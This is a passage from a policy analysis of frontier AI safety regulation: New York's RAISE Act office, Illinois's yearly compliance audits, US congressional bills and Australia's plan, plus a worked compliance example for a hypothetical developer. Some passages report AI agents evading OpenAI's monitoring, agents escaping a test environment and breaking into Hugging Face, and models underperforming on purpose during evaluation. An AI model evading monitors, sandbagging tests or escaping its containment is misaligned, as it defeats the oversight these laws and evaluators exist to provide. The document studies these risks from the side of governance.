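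The fees are meant to cover all of the office's direct and indirect costs. This should protect it from budget cuts and could let it hire virologists or security engineers without taxpayer money. But the act says developers pay "in pro rata shares" without specifying what the shares are proportional to. The office could divide the bill by revenue, by number of models or equally. A developer just above the $500 million threshold would pay less if the bill were divided by revenue than if it were divided equally.

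Putting the office inside a financial regulator may also make it easier for states to share safety reports. Narayan (2026), in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, proposes that states use an existing platform for financial regulators to exchange confidential reports securely. The act already lets the office pass incident reports and internal-use summaries to other government bodies, and exempts the transmitted copies from public-records requests. Without such an exchange, three states could each receive a short report about the same incident, and none of them might see the whole pattern. However, each additional recipient is another place from which a thief could steal the reports.

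### No proposed rules so far

The office, called DIGIT (Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust), does not appear to have proposed any rules under section 1429. It opened its registration portal on 10 November, and a week later Attorney General Letitia James announced an enforcement unit for the act that was still hiring. EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) describes both steps and mentions no draft rules. Agencies normally have to invite public comment before adopting a rule, so the law will almost certainly take effect without any.

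This is not surprising for such a new office. Spangler reports that Hochul announced its first full-time employee, deputy director Marc Gilman, on 21 September, little more than three months before the start date. Gilman is a technology lawyer who had been head of compliance at an AI security company. His background suits a law about documents and deadlines, but the office will also need people who can judge the quality of a virology test.

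The lack of rules will hurt developers less than it would have under Canada's AIDA. In New York, a developer can use the text of S8828 to write a framework on the ten subjects and report an incident on time, but it cannot know how much detail counts as "in detail". Most developers will probably submit the framework they already publish for California and wait to see whether anyone objects.

Hochul said in September that the state could look into further safeguards, such as a "kill switch" for shutting a model down, according to Spangler. The office could ask developers to describe how they would shut a model down, since their frameworks must explain how they respond to critical safety incidents. But as with a limit on uplift, it would probably need a new statute to make them build the switch.

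### A yearly audit in Illinois

Governor JB Pritzker signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, or SB 315, on 6 July 2026. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) reports that the act made Illinois the first state to require frontier developers to have an independent third party audit their compliance. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) also lists stronger duties on internal whistleblower reporting and a clause that stops cities and counties from regulating AI.

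The audit duty applies to developers with more than $500 million in revenue. It begins on 1 January 2028 and, according to Wilson Sonsini (2026), so does the duty to have a framework. The framework delay will make little practical difference because the same companies already have to publish one in California.

Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) presents the act as a move from transparency to verification. That description is fair if verification is understood to mean what Latham & Watkins calls a compliance audit, in which the auditor checks whether a company did what the law and its own framework require. A company could pass this audit and still do badly in a safety evaluation, in which experts test what a model can do.

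### Which standards are "generally accepted"?

Illinois expects auditors to follow "generally accepted" standards and best practices. In accounting, "generally accepted" has a settled meaning because recognised bodies have spent decades writing rules on when a company may count a sale as revenue and how an auditor should check that it did so correctly. An auditor who ignores those rules can lose their licence or be found liable in court.

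Frontier AI has several candidates for an audit standard, but each covers only part of what an audit needs to check. The management standard ISO/IEC 42001, which the European Commission judged unsuitable for the EU AI Act, would let an auditor check that a company has procedures, responsible staff and regular reviews, but Birch could have all of these and still release its model.

The EU's code of practice is much more detailed. An auditor could use its list of security measures almost as a checklist, for instance by asking for the register of devices that store the model weights. But experts drafted the code for providers and the AI Office, and it lets each provider decide how much risk is acceptable. Meta, which has refused to sign it, would probably dispute that it is generally accepted.

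An auditor could also look to practices that the leading developers share. Most of them, for example, set thresholds for dangerous capabilities, but they define those thresholds so differently that it is hard to identify a "best practice". If auditors treated common practice as the standard, the companies being audited would be setting their own standard.

General standards for assurance work, which accountants use when they check something other than financial accounts, are more settled. They cover how to plan the work, collect evidence and stay independent. They also require suitable criteria that are clear enough for different auditors to reach reasonably consistent conclusions. An auditor of a frontier developer can therefore follow these standards when conducting the audit, but has very little guidance on what a sound test of biological risk looks like.

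California must publish criteria for approving auditors under its voluntary scheme, SB 813, by 1 May 2027, eight months before the Illinois audit duty begins. If those criteria are good, Illinois developers and auditors may well adopt them, and the voluntary scheme would then help to define the compulsory duty. California's independence standards under AB 1405 start in 2029, too late for the first Illinois audits.

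### What an auditor could conclude about Alder and Birch

Suppose both hypothetical developers hire an auditor for 2028. The auditor asks Alder for its release dates, the two test teams' reports and the dates the teams finished. One report is dated three weeks after the release. The auditor can conclude without knowing any biology that Alder broke its promise to wait for both teams.

But the auditor needs good access. If Alder released 12 versions of its models in the year and skipped the second team for two of them, an auditor who checked three releases at random would have about a 55% chance of missing both breaches. Checking six would still leave about a 23% chance. With only 12 releases, a careful auditor would check them all. According to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026), the act regulates auditors' access and how the results are reported, kept and published.

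In its framework, Birch promises suitable methods and proportionate mitigations. The auditor finds minutes of a meeting where senior staff discussed the 25-point rise and decided that refusal training was proportionate. The auditor could then write any of three things.

- **Birch complied.** Staff made the judgement that the framework asked for, and the minutes prove it. This would be literally correct and would give customers a misleading impression of safety.
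- **Birch did not comply.** Refusal training was plainly not enough for such a large rise. Birch would reply that the auditor had replaced the company's judgement with a standard of their own, and the auditor would have no accepted standard to cite.
- **The promise cannot be audited.** The framework does not contain criteria that would let an auditor reach a conclusion about proportionality.

The last option would be the most honest and useful, particularly if the published results include it. A company whose competitors have clean audits would not want to explain why its own promises were too vague to check. But an auditor who hopes to be hired again next year has a reason to prefer the first.

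The audit could therefore make vague promises more attractive. In California, Alder's breach might go unpunished if no employee reported it. In Illinois, the auditor will probably find it, which gives Alder's lawyers another reason to weaken the promise, while Birch faces no comparable risk.

Large developers are likely to publish one framework for all three states, because the states require it to cover nearly the same subjects. If New York's office required each framework to name its tests and stopping points, Illinois auditors would therefore have something definite to check. Neither state has announced a plan to combine New York's rulemaking with Illinois's audits, and New York would have to issue the rule before the 2028 audits for it to help in the first year.

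### Who is competent, and who is independent?

Large accounting firms know how to run compliance audits and have long worked under rules that limit their financial ties to clients. But few of their staff could judge whether testers drew out a model's full abilities or whether the model underperformed on purpose. Specialist evaluators such as METR and Apollo Research can, but they are small and have less experience giving formal opinions that a court might rely on. The obvious solution would be a joint team, with accountants checking the dates and documents and specialists checking the tests.

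New York may help produce more specialists. On 10 November, the state announced a centre that will test frontier systems independently, do research and train AI safety experts (Spangler, 2026, *AI testing facility to be opened in NYS, Gov. Hochul says*). The RAISE Act does not require developers to give the centre access to unreleased models, so the centre will need their cooperation to test those models.

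Independence is a harder problem than expertise because the developer hires the auditor. The same is true of financial audits, but a large accounting firm has thousands of clients and can afford to lose one. There are only a few large frontier developers, so a specialist auditor with five of them as clients would lose a fifth of that business by offending one, if they all paid similar fees. Staff also move between developers and auditors, as two contributors to Carnegie's report on California's law did.

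Familiar remedies would help, such as requiring companies to change auditors every few years, banning auditors from selling them other services, or having the state choose the auditor and bill the developer. New York already funds its own office in a similar way, by billing developers. Frequent rotation would be difficult because few firms are qualified and each new auditor would spend months learning how a company trains and tests its models.

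Specialist evaluators may also end up auditing their own work. If METR advises a developer on how to monitor its AI agents and audits the monitoring a year later, it has a reason to find that the advice worked. Illinois would do better if developers used different organisations for the two jobs.

### Evaluators already inside the companies

Developers have recently given outsiders much more access to their work than any US state law requires. On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced that it had given six METR staff access similar to an employee's, and compared them to the examiners regulators station inside banks. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish. In mid-November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organization works within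 an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for publication delays.

Anthropic's comparison of METR to bank examiners is only partly right. Their access may be similar, but METR is inside Anthropic because Anthropic agreed to it, whereas bank examiners work for a regulator that the bank cannot send away.

Such access has already revealed gaps in OpenAI's monitoring. Two researchers, from METR and Redwood Research, spent three weeks testing the system that OpenAI used in July to watch its own AI agents. METR reported on 22 October that they had found several ways for an agent to avoid monitoring. They also learned that when the tests began, OpenAI was not monitoring its reinforcement learning runs, in which a model trains by trial and error. OpenAI now monitors every such run for its most capable models.

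An Illinois auditor might have treated the same facts differently. OpenAI wrote in its May 2026 framework that it continuously monitored the environments where it ran models, and the auditor would have to decide whether that covered training. If it did, the unmonitored runs would be a breach; otherwise OpenAI would pass on this point, however serious the gap was. METR didn't have to decide this, because it was looking for weaknesses rather than checking whether OpenAI had kept its commitments.

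An embedded evaluator can investigate any suspicion within the scope of its agreement and report dangers that no rule mentions, but the developer negotiates that scope, as OpenAI did for the Hugging Face investigation. A statutory auditor comes every year whether or not the company agrees, but must assess the company against its own commitments.

Developers have been more willing to accept the first kind. Anthropic supported SB 53, whose final version had no audits, and a federal bill it circulated this autumn would have let evaluators work without a licence. OpenAI opposed SB 1047, which included yearly audits, though it has since called for SB 53 to be stronger. In California, the main technology trade associations still opposed SB 53 after legislators cut the audits. Their objections about paperwork errors and stolen summaries apply more strongly to an audit, which is likely to find more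 errors and gives another organisation access to sensitive records.

The risk of theft is a good reason to let auditors read the most dangerous material only on the company's own computers. It is a weaker reason to have no audit, since Anthropic and OpenAI have already voluntarily given outsiders this kind of access. The audit duty will matter most for large developers that have not done so.

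## Proposals in the US Congress and Australia

By early December 2026, members of the US Congress had made three major proposals on frontier AI, and the Australian government had announced a plan. None of these is law. All three US proposals would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block a dangerous model, a power that California and New York have not given to any agency. Any bill that has not passed will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027, so the sponsors will almost certainly have to start again.

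### Federal testing without a statute

The US federal government already reviews some models before release. President Donald Trump signed an executive order at the start of June setting up voluntary reviews of new frontier models by federal agencies, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, also tests models before release under agreements with their developers.

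Under a voluntary agreement, a developer can negotiate what it hands over. The Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, a bill described by the Office of Rep. George Whitesides, would let federal evaluators request a company's internal figures on how much of its AI development is now done by AI, including estimates of work completed without human review. The proposal suggests that the voluntary agreements do not already guarantee evaluators these figures.

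In June, OpenAI proposed making CAISI's evaluation compulsory. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) pointed out two weaknesses in that plan: CAISI could not stop a release, and a developer could go ahead if CAISI missed its deadline. If the deadline were six weeks and a proper test of biological risk took eight, the developer could release the model before anyone had the result. The requirement's strength would therefore depend on how many staff CAISI had.

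The federal arrangement has also become less voluntary. In June, the White House was sceptical of strict requirements on companies, according to Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026). Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) report in *The strongest AI bills yet* that by December a White House body called the SI Force had given frontier developers until the end of the month to hire external safety auditors. They also describe the administration's current approach as, in effect, approval before release.

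A developer may find it hard to refuse such a request from the White House, whatever its legal force. But a later president could drop the arrangement without asking Congress, and no statute sets out what a company's model must do to pass.

### The FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act grew out of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, a 269-page discussion draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte (Republican) and Lori Trahan (Democrat) released on 4 June. They introduced the shorter FRONTIER Act as H.R. 9925 on 23 July, and the House referred it to two committees, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). Trahan has since revised the bill. Obernolte has not formally joined the new version, though Trahan says they are still talking.

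The July version sorted developers into three tiers. *Congress moves at tech pace*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, explains that any developer that trained a model with more than 10^26 operations counted as a frontier developer and had to produce transparency and incident reports. "Large" and "very large" developers had further duties. A supporter quoted by the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte said the bill tied coverage to substantial spending on AI research and development. A spending test can cover a company that has raised billions of dollars but sold very little, whereas California's revenue threshold would leave it among the smaller developers.

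The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026) shows that the July text itself set out many requirements. Developers had to publish a transparency report before or when they deployed a new or substantially modified model. The report had to cover the model's capabilities, intended uses, restrictions and risk assessments. Large developers also had to report catastrophic risks to the government, including risks from internal use. A company could start writing these documents without waiting for a regulator, particularly if it already wrote similar ones for California.

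Independent verification would have taken longer to set up. An Under Secretary of Commerce was to license and oversee "independent verification organisations", private bodies that would assess the very large developers. Until the Under Secretary had decided which organisations deserved a licence, developers could have hired only unlicensed evaluators.

The July bill set a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation per day. The maximum for a report published 30 days late would be $30 million if a court treated the delay as one continuing violation, compared with $1 million in California. State attorneys general who opted in could have enforced the law alongside the federal attorney general, so enforcement would not have depended entirely on the administration in office.

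The duty to report incidents was the part most likely to cause arguments, because it depended on the meaning of "critical safety incident". The Institute for Security and Technology, commenting on OpenAI's use of the same term, recalled a 2022 federal law on reporting cyber incidents at critical infrastructure. Four years after Congress passed that law, the definition of a reportable incident was still not settled. The Hugging Face break-in raised the same problem in California, even though that state's act does define the term.

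The bill also included few provisions for the office that would do this work. The June draft had authorised $100 million a year for three years and let the government pay technical experts above the normal federal scale. According to *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, another LessWrong essay, the July bill dropped these provisions and established the Under Secretary's office through little more than a definition. It did not mention CAISI. An office with no money for virologists would struggle to judge whether an evaluator was competent.

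The revised version has no binding federal safety standards, and Hashim and colleagues call it the least prescriptive of the three proposals. A developer would still decide how much risk was acceptable, as in California, but the government could overrule that decision by blocking the model.

### Approval before release: the MONITOR Act

Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December as part of a package of AI safety measures, according to a news release carried by Targeted News Service. It would create a licensing system requiring developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Like FRONTIER, it relies on independent verification organisations for evaluations.

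MONITOR would require a developer to win the regulator's approval before selling a model, whereas the EU's code of practice lets a developer release a model before the AI Office has assessed its report. Delay under MONITOR would therefore cost the developer money, which would give it a reason to supply good evidence early.

The same feature makes a slow regulator much more disruptive. If the approval duty began before the regulator could process applications, either releases would stop or the government would have to let models through without a proper review. A transparency law avoids this problem because a company can publish a report even if the regulator is not ready to review it.

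### Government standards: the SAFE AI Act

Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer released an outline of the SAFE AI Act on 19 November and a discussion draft on 2 December. The bill is the only one of the three with sponsors from both parties, as Maloy is a Republican. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) lists safety frameworks, incident reporting and greater transparency among the bill's duties, with civil penalties for violations. Beyer said the sponsors were still seeking advice on the text.

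This proposal would leave the most rules for the regulator to write. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and government evaluators stationed inside the companies would test them before any deployment, internal or external. The Commerce Secretary could block a model that seemed unacceptably dangerous. In principle, the standards could settle questions that California and the EU code leave to the developer, such as how far a model may raise novices' success rate in laboratory work.

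CAISI could also require a company to specify "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities", or on the inputs to developing its models, and to stay within them. Limits on inputs would be easier to enforce, because inspectors can count chips and computing operations. Limits on capability growth would need an agreed way to measure it, and a company's models might improve slowly on one set of tests and quickly on another. CAISI could also demand a specified level of human oversight, a power that Hashim and colleagues think would in effect allow it to ban fully automated AI research.

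Developers would also be liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. This liability depends much less on the regulator. If such a law had been in force in July, Hugging Face could have sued OpenAI over the break-in without waiting for an agency to define an adequate test environment.

The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost as soon as the act became law, but most of the other measures would start only after 18 months. If the president signed the act on 1 March 2027, most of its duties would begin in September 2028. Until then, the act's main constraint on developers would be the threat of an emergency order, which Jacobs describes as a power for cases of "serious and immediate danger". A developer with a worrying but less urgent test result would have few new duties. Hashim and colleagues consider the delay the proposal's biggest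 problem.

The delay gives the government time to write the standards, and a year was not enough for South Korea to write its safety notice. But the SAFE AI Act's sponsors could have set a shorter delay, with little downside, for duties that need no technical standard, such as reporting incidents.

### What Anthropic would make the government prove

On 16 October, Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. An Anthropic spokesperson said the draft reflected proposals the company had advocated since June and called them "sensible policies".

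The draft relies on private evaluators, who would periodically evaluate a developer and its models. They would have to register with the Commerce Department but would not need a licence. Registration identifies evaluators to the department, but licensing would also let it demand qualifications and remove those who do poor work. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), developers could pay their own evaluators as long as the payment did not depend on the results. This condition rules out a bonus for a clean report, but evaluators, like the auditors in Illinois, would still want to be hired again.

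An evaluator that found an "imminent enumerated risk" would have to tell the department within 72 hours of completing its assessment. On that wording, an evaluator that found the danger in the first week of a six-week assessment could wait until three days after the assessment ended before telling anyone in government.

Under Anthropic's draft, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls. California uses the same numbers to define catastrophic risk, but there they determine what developers must write about, not when officials can act. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (The Next Web, October 2026) reported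 that the government would have to make its case in court.

Officials could find it very hard to prove that harm from biological weapons is "imminent". Birch, the hypothetical developer from the California example, had a study showing that its model raised novices' success rate by 25 percentage points. Even if officials could show that someone would probably misuse the model, that person might first need a year of laboratory work. On the day of release, the harm would be foreseeable but arguably not imminent. If Birch had published the weights, officials who waited until the harm was imminent would be too late to recall the copies.

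There is a reasonable case for a demanding test. A government that can block a product on vague grounds can use that power against companies it dislikes, and a blocked release could cost a developer a lot of money. A court hearing protects against abuse. But Congress could keep the hearing and drop the word "imminent", so that officials would have to prove that a risk was serious but not that disaster was close.

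Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, called the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argued that it might make a dangerous release legally harder to stop than it is today. This is plausible, because a statute that names the only grounds for blocking a model can remove other powers officials might have used.

The SAFE AI Act would give officials an emergency power and a separate power to refuse unacceptably dangerous models. Anthropic's draft has something close to the emergency power but nothing like the power to refuse a model.

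### Should federal law override the states?

Congress can override, or preempt, state laws on the same subject. The June draft would have preempted state laws on AI development for three years, and Trahan faced considerable criticism for this. The July bill narrowed the override to three functions and left states free to regulate how companies deploy AI. According to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, Senate negotiators were working in September on another draft that would have overridden state AI laws, imposed a duty of care on developers and let the government block unsafe models. Anthropic's draft would also have overridden some state laws, though the company said that wording was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

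The three proposals on the table in December would all leave stronger state laws in place.

Supporters of an override want developers to face one set of rules. Representative Scott Peters, a Democratic sponsor of the July bill, praised its "clear, uniform" standards as an alternative to a fifty-state patchwork. The problem is small so far, because the three state laws are very similar and a company can meet their different incident deadlines by following the shortest. The argument will be much stronger if more states act and each requires its own tests or approved evaluators for the same model.

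Opponents worry about losing protections that the federal law does not replace. In *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, Americans for Responsible Innovation objected that the July bill would preempt state safeguards and gave whistleblowers no way to report violations. Jacobs calls the SAFE AI Act "a floor – not a ceiling", and Maloy wants to let her state, Utah, set safeguards. Her support suggests that the disagreement does not simply follow party lines.

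The Institute for Law & AI took a position between the two. It opposed passing the June draft as written, but would have welcomed a similar bill that overrode fewer state laws and gave the federal government somewhat stronger powers. That seems the right way to judge an override, since it makes a developer's duties clearer only if the federal law contains duties of its own. Timing also matters, because if Congress suspended state duties at once and the federal ones started 18 months later, developers would have fewer obligations in between than they have now.

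### Australia's six duties

The Australian government announced six duties for AI developers on 10 November 2026. The plan is at an earlier stage than the American proposals because the government still has to turn it into legislation, which a future regulator would then apply. Companies can use the announcement to decide which subjects to prepare for, but they need the wording of a statute to work out which models are covered, when each duty starts and what happens if they fail to comply.

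Australia could still avoid part of Canada's difficulty with AIDA if its drafters put the definitions and start dates in the statute and leave only the technical tests to the regulator.

### How much each proposal settles about independent evaluation

The American proposals all call for someone other than the developer to examine its models. They differ most on who that should be and what would happen after a bad result.

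| Proposal | Who evaluates | What could stop a release |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, as revised | Independent verification organisations | A government order against a dangerous model |
| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organisations | Lack of government approval |
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside the company | Failure to meet federal standards, or an order from the Commerce Secretary |
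| Anthropic's draft | Private evaluators registered with the Commerce Department | Proof of an imminent catastrophic risk |
| OpenAI's June proposal | CAISI | Nothing in the evaluation itself |

In Australia, no evaluation will be compulsory until Parliament legislates.

The SAFE AI Act would require the earliest tests, before a company uses a model even internally. This requirement would not necessarily have prevented the Hugging Face break-in, because the agents escaped during a test. Evaluators would also need rules on how to isolate a model while they test it.

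Government evaluators have no commercial reason to please the developer, but there may not be enough of them. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* describes CAISI as short of resources and talent and mentions the recent departures of Chris Fall and Paul Christiano. Private organisations could hire evaluators faster and pay them more. The government would then have to check those organisations, which takes fewer people than testing every model but requires much of the same expertise.

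## What one developer would have to do under all of them

Cedar, a hypothetical developer in California, had annual revenue of $2 billion in 2026 and 2027. It plans to train a model with 3 × 10^26 operations and release it on 14 March 2028 in the EU, California, New York, Illinois and South Korea. It will sell access to the model but keep the weights private, and it has signed the EU's code of practice. The example assumes that these laws stay as they stood in December 2026 and that South Korea adopts its safety notice as drafted.

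### Before training

Cedar approves the training run on 2 August 2027 and starts it on 1 September. It must notify the Commission within two weeks of the approval, because the EU deadline runs from when a provider learns that a model will reach 10^25 operations. If the run takes 90 days at a steady pace, it will pass the European threshold after three days and the American one after 30.

If Cedar notifies the Commission on 16 August, the last possible day, it has until 13 September to finish its Safety and Security Framework. The AI Office gets an unredacted copy soon after Cedar approves the framework.

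California and New York treat a company as a frontier developer once it begins training a model for which it intends to use more than 10^26 operations. Neither state gives a new large developer extra time, so Cedar must publish a frontier AI framework on its website by 1 September. Illinois requires the same document from 1 January 2028.

Cedar must also file a disclosure statement with two state regulators and pay a share of their costs. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) requires the statement before a large developer may "develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model even partly in the state. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* has almost the same wording. If Cedar does all its development in California, it can file both statements just before release. If some of the engineers training the model work in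 a New York office, it has to file in New York before they start.

Both states require the same facts about owners and contacts, but each also requires the addresses of the company's offices in that state. New York's statement normally lasts two years and Illinois's lasts one. Cedar should check the statutes, because KPMG's side-by-side comparison, *State AI Safety Laws* (2026), lists the statement and the fee only for Illinois.

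### Before release

Cedar can use one public framework in all three states if it writes that framework to New York's standard. The frameworks that California and New York require cover the same ten subjects, and Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* describes them as identical, but New York's must describe those subjects "in detail". Illinois went back to California's looser wording.

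The EU framework is harder to merge with the American one because it has to cover harmful manipulation, forecast when the company's models will reach new risk tiers, and name who is responsible for each part of the work. Cedar could publish one long document that includes all this, but the three states can penalise a large developer for breaking any promise in its frontier AI framework. Cedar's lawyers will probably prefer a short public framework and a longer European document that only the AI Office sees in full. The engineers can still work from one set of procedures.

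The code's testing rules largely determine Cedar's schedule in early 2028. If the main evaluations take 20 business days, they have to start by 15 February to finish the day before release, which leaves no time to fix any problems they find. Cedar also needs outside evaluators. If it looks for them through a public call lasting another 20 business days, the call has to open by 18 January. A company that expects problems should start testing early versions of the model the previous autumn.

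Cedar can use the same test results everywhere. The US states require it to follow whatever testing plan its framework contains, so it can list in that plan the tests it already has to run for the EU. It can also send the results to South Korea's science minister. The South Korean safety duty has conditions on technology and risk as well as compute, but Cedar will find it hard to argue that a model this large doesn't meet them.

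### Release day

By 14 March, Cedar has to publish a transparency report for California, New York and Illinois. A system card can serve as the report in all three states, but Illinois also requires the summaries of risk assessments, results and outside evaluation to be in a machine-readable format. The clause that lets a developer use a system card covers the report's contents but doesn't mention its format, so Cedar should publish a structured data file alongside its usual PDF. The Illinois act doesn't name a format or list the fields, so developers could publish files that are hard to compare automatically.

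The AI Office receives the confidential Model Report the same day. The system card cannot replace it, because the Model Report must include the full justification for the release and random examples from the tests. Cedar can write the Model Report first and shorten it for the public. It should then check that the two versions agree, because an optimistic public summary of a worrying confidential result could be a misleading statement under the state laws.

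Cedar also publishes the summary of its training content that the EU requires and has its other Article 53 documents ready. In South Korea, it must have its user notice and labels in place.

### Every quarter

Large developers must send the three states a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. The summaries go to California's Office of Emergency Services, the new office in New York's financial regulator and Illinois's emergency management agency. Cedar makes 12 such filings a year, but it needs to write only four documents because the wording of the duty is nearly identical in each state.

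Illinois is less clear than the other two states about who can choose a different schedule. Its clause lets the developer specify one and "communicate" it in writing, "with written updates, as appropriate and agreed upon by the Agency". This could mean that the agency must agree to the schedule or only to the updates. Cedar can avoid the question by filing every three months.

Cedar's directors and officers also review anonymous internal complaints each quarter, as California and Illinois require. If this is one of Cedar's most capable models, the EU's AI Office will normally expect an updated Model Report by mid-September.

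### Every year

Cedar reviews its framework annually under the three state laws and the EU code. One review can cover all four if it also records any departures from the EU framework. California and Illinois also require Cedar to inform safety staff of their whistleblower rights, through a permanent notice at work or in writing each year.

The Illinois audit is the largest yearly addition. Cedar must hire an independent auditor in 2028, but the act sets neither a date for the report nor the period it should cover. An auditor hired in January could watch the company prepare for the March release, while one hired in December would have to reconstruct those preparations from records.

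The auditor may see all the materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted documents. Cedar may insist that the auditor read these on its premises and may restrict note-taking. That protects secrets, but an auditor who can't keep notes will struggle to defend a critical finding that Cedar disputes.

The auditor's report must state whether Cedar has "substantially complied", explain any material deviations and assess the company's internal controls. DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) points out that the act does not define those controls. Within 30 days of receiving the report, Cedar must publish a summary of its findings and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the emergency management agency and the Attorney General.

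DLA Piper also found that the act gives the state no explicit right to see the unredacted report. But the act exempts unredacted audit reports "in the possession of" the two agencies from public-records requests, so legislators apparently expected the state to hold some of them.

The audit cannot replace the outside evaluation under the EU code, because that evaluation tests the model itself. The audit covers only the section of the Illinois act on frameworks, transparency reports and related duties. Incident reporting is in another section, so an auditor would examine it only as far as Cedar's framework deals with incidents.

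### The duties by law

| | EU | California | New York | Illinois | South Korea |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before operating | Notice to the Commission | No filing | Disclosure statement and fee | Disclosure statement and fee | Local representative, if required |
| Risk framework | Full copy to the AI Office | Public | Public, "in detail" | Public | Risk-management system, with results sent to the minister |
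| At release | Model Report to the AI Office; public training summary | Public transparency report | Public transparency report | Public transparency report with machine-readable summaries | Notice to users; labels on output |
| During the year | Model Report update, normally every six months | Quarterly internal-use summary to the state | Quarterly internal-use summary to the state | Quarterly internal-use summary to the state | Continuing risk management |
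| Once a year | Framework review | Framework review | Framework review | Framework review and independent audit | Continuing risk management |
| Maximum fine for Cedar | $60 million (3% of turnover) | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million per violation | About $20,000 |

A federal standard could eventually replace some of the state filings. Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* (2026) describes provisions in all three laws that let developers follow an equivalent federal standard instead. In California and New York, these provisions cover only incident reporting. The Illinois provision covers the whole act, but applies only if the federal standard requires independent audits.

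None of the three laws accepts compliance with the EU code as a substitute, so Cedar must satisfy each regime separately, even where the work behind the documents is the same. A different bill in the Illinois General Assembly would let a developer with a similar safety protocol satisfy one of the bill's duties by agreeing to be bound by the code's safety and security requirements, but the law Illinois enacted has no such clause.

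### Someone steals the weights

At 9 a.m. on Monday 5 June 2028, Cedar's security staff discover that a thief has copied the model's weights. Nobody has been hurt, and there is no sign yet that anyone has used the copy.

| Law | Must Cedar report the theft? | If someone later uses the copy to injure a person |
|---|---|---|
| EU code | Yes, to the AI Office within 5 days (by 10 June) | Within 15 days for serious harm to health, or 10 days for a death |
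| South Korea's draft notice | Possibly, to the ministry within 24 hours (by 9 a.m. on 6 June) | Probably, within 24 hours |
| California | No | To the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days |
| New York | No | To the financial regulator's new office within 72 hours |
| Illinois | No | To the emergency management agency and the Attorney General within 72 hours |

Whether Cedar must report in South Korea depends on how the ministry finally defines a safety incident. The draft definition includes violations of fundamental rights, which extend to property, but it is unclear whether the ministry meant to cover theft from the developer itself. With only 24 hours to decide, Cedar would be wise to report. If it reported on 6 June, its two follow-up reports would be due by 13 and 21 June.

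The three American laws clearly do not require Cedar to report the theft, because nobody has been hurt. A developer has 24 hours to warn the authorities when "a critical safety incident" poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, but this theft is not yet such an incident. Even if Cedar learned that the thief belonged to a terrorist group planning an attack, the wording would not clearly require a warning until someone was hurt. Cedar would presumably call the police anyway, but a safety law should not leave that to the developer.

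The whistleblower provisions of California's act use a wider definition, under which a theft of weights also counts if it causes damage to or loss of property, according to the text in AGORA. This definition helps determine which employees are protected but doesn't affect what the company must report. A member of Cedar's security team who reasonably believed the theft created a specific and substantial danger could therefore have the right to warn the Attorney General about it, even though the company would not have to report it.

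Illinois might learn of the theft through the audit. Suppose Cedar's framework promises to encrypt every stored copy of the weights, and the thief found an unencrypted one. Cedar has violated its framework, so all three states could seek a penalty, and the auditor should report the violation if it is material. But the report might not appear until the following year, and Cedar could redact details that would expose its security. If every copy was encrypted and the thief got in another way, the auditor might have nothing to report.

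If someone is later hurt, Cedar can send the three states almost the same short report, with the date, a plain description and the reasons the event qualifies. Cedar should also state whether the incident involved internal use of the model, because California's and New York's reporting forms must include that item. In Illinois and New York, the 72 hours can start before Cedar has finished investigating. The AI Office needs the code's longer report and regular updates.

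### Cedar with $100 million in revenue

Suppose Cedar trains the same model but has revenue of only $100 million, and no larger company controls it. A training run of this size would cost about $300 million by Clark's 2024 estimate, so this Cedar is a start-up spending far more of its investors' money than it earns.

The developer is no longer a large frontier developer, so most of its American duties end. It no longer needs a public framework, quarterly summaries, disclosure statements, an anonymous reporting channel or an audit. Its transparency report needs to include only basic product information. It still has to report critical safety incidents, avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and follow the whistleblower rules in California and Illinois.

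However, the main penalty clauses in all three states apply only to large developers. If the smaller Cedar fails to report a stolen model that has caused a death, it breaks the law but does not face the million-dollar penalty.

Its EU duties stay the same, because the European threshold depends on compute, not revenue. Its maximum fine is €15 million, a much larger share of its revenue than the 3% the original Cedar risks. South Korea's safety duty also has no revenue threshold.

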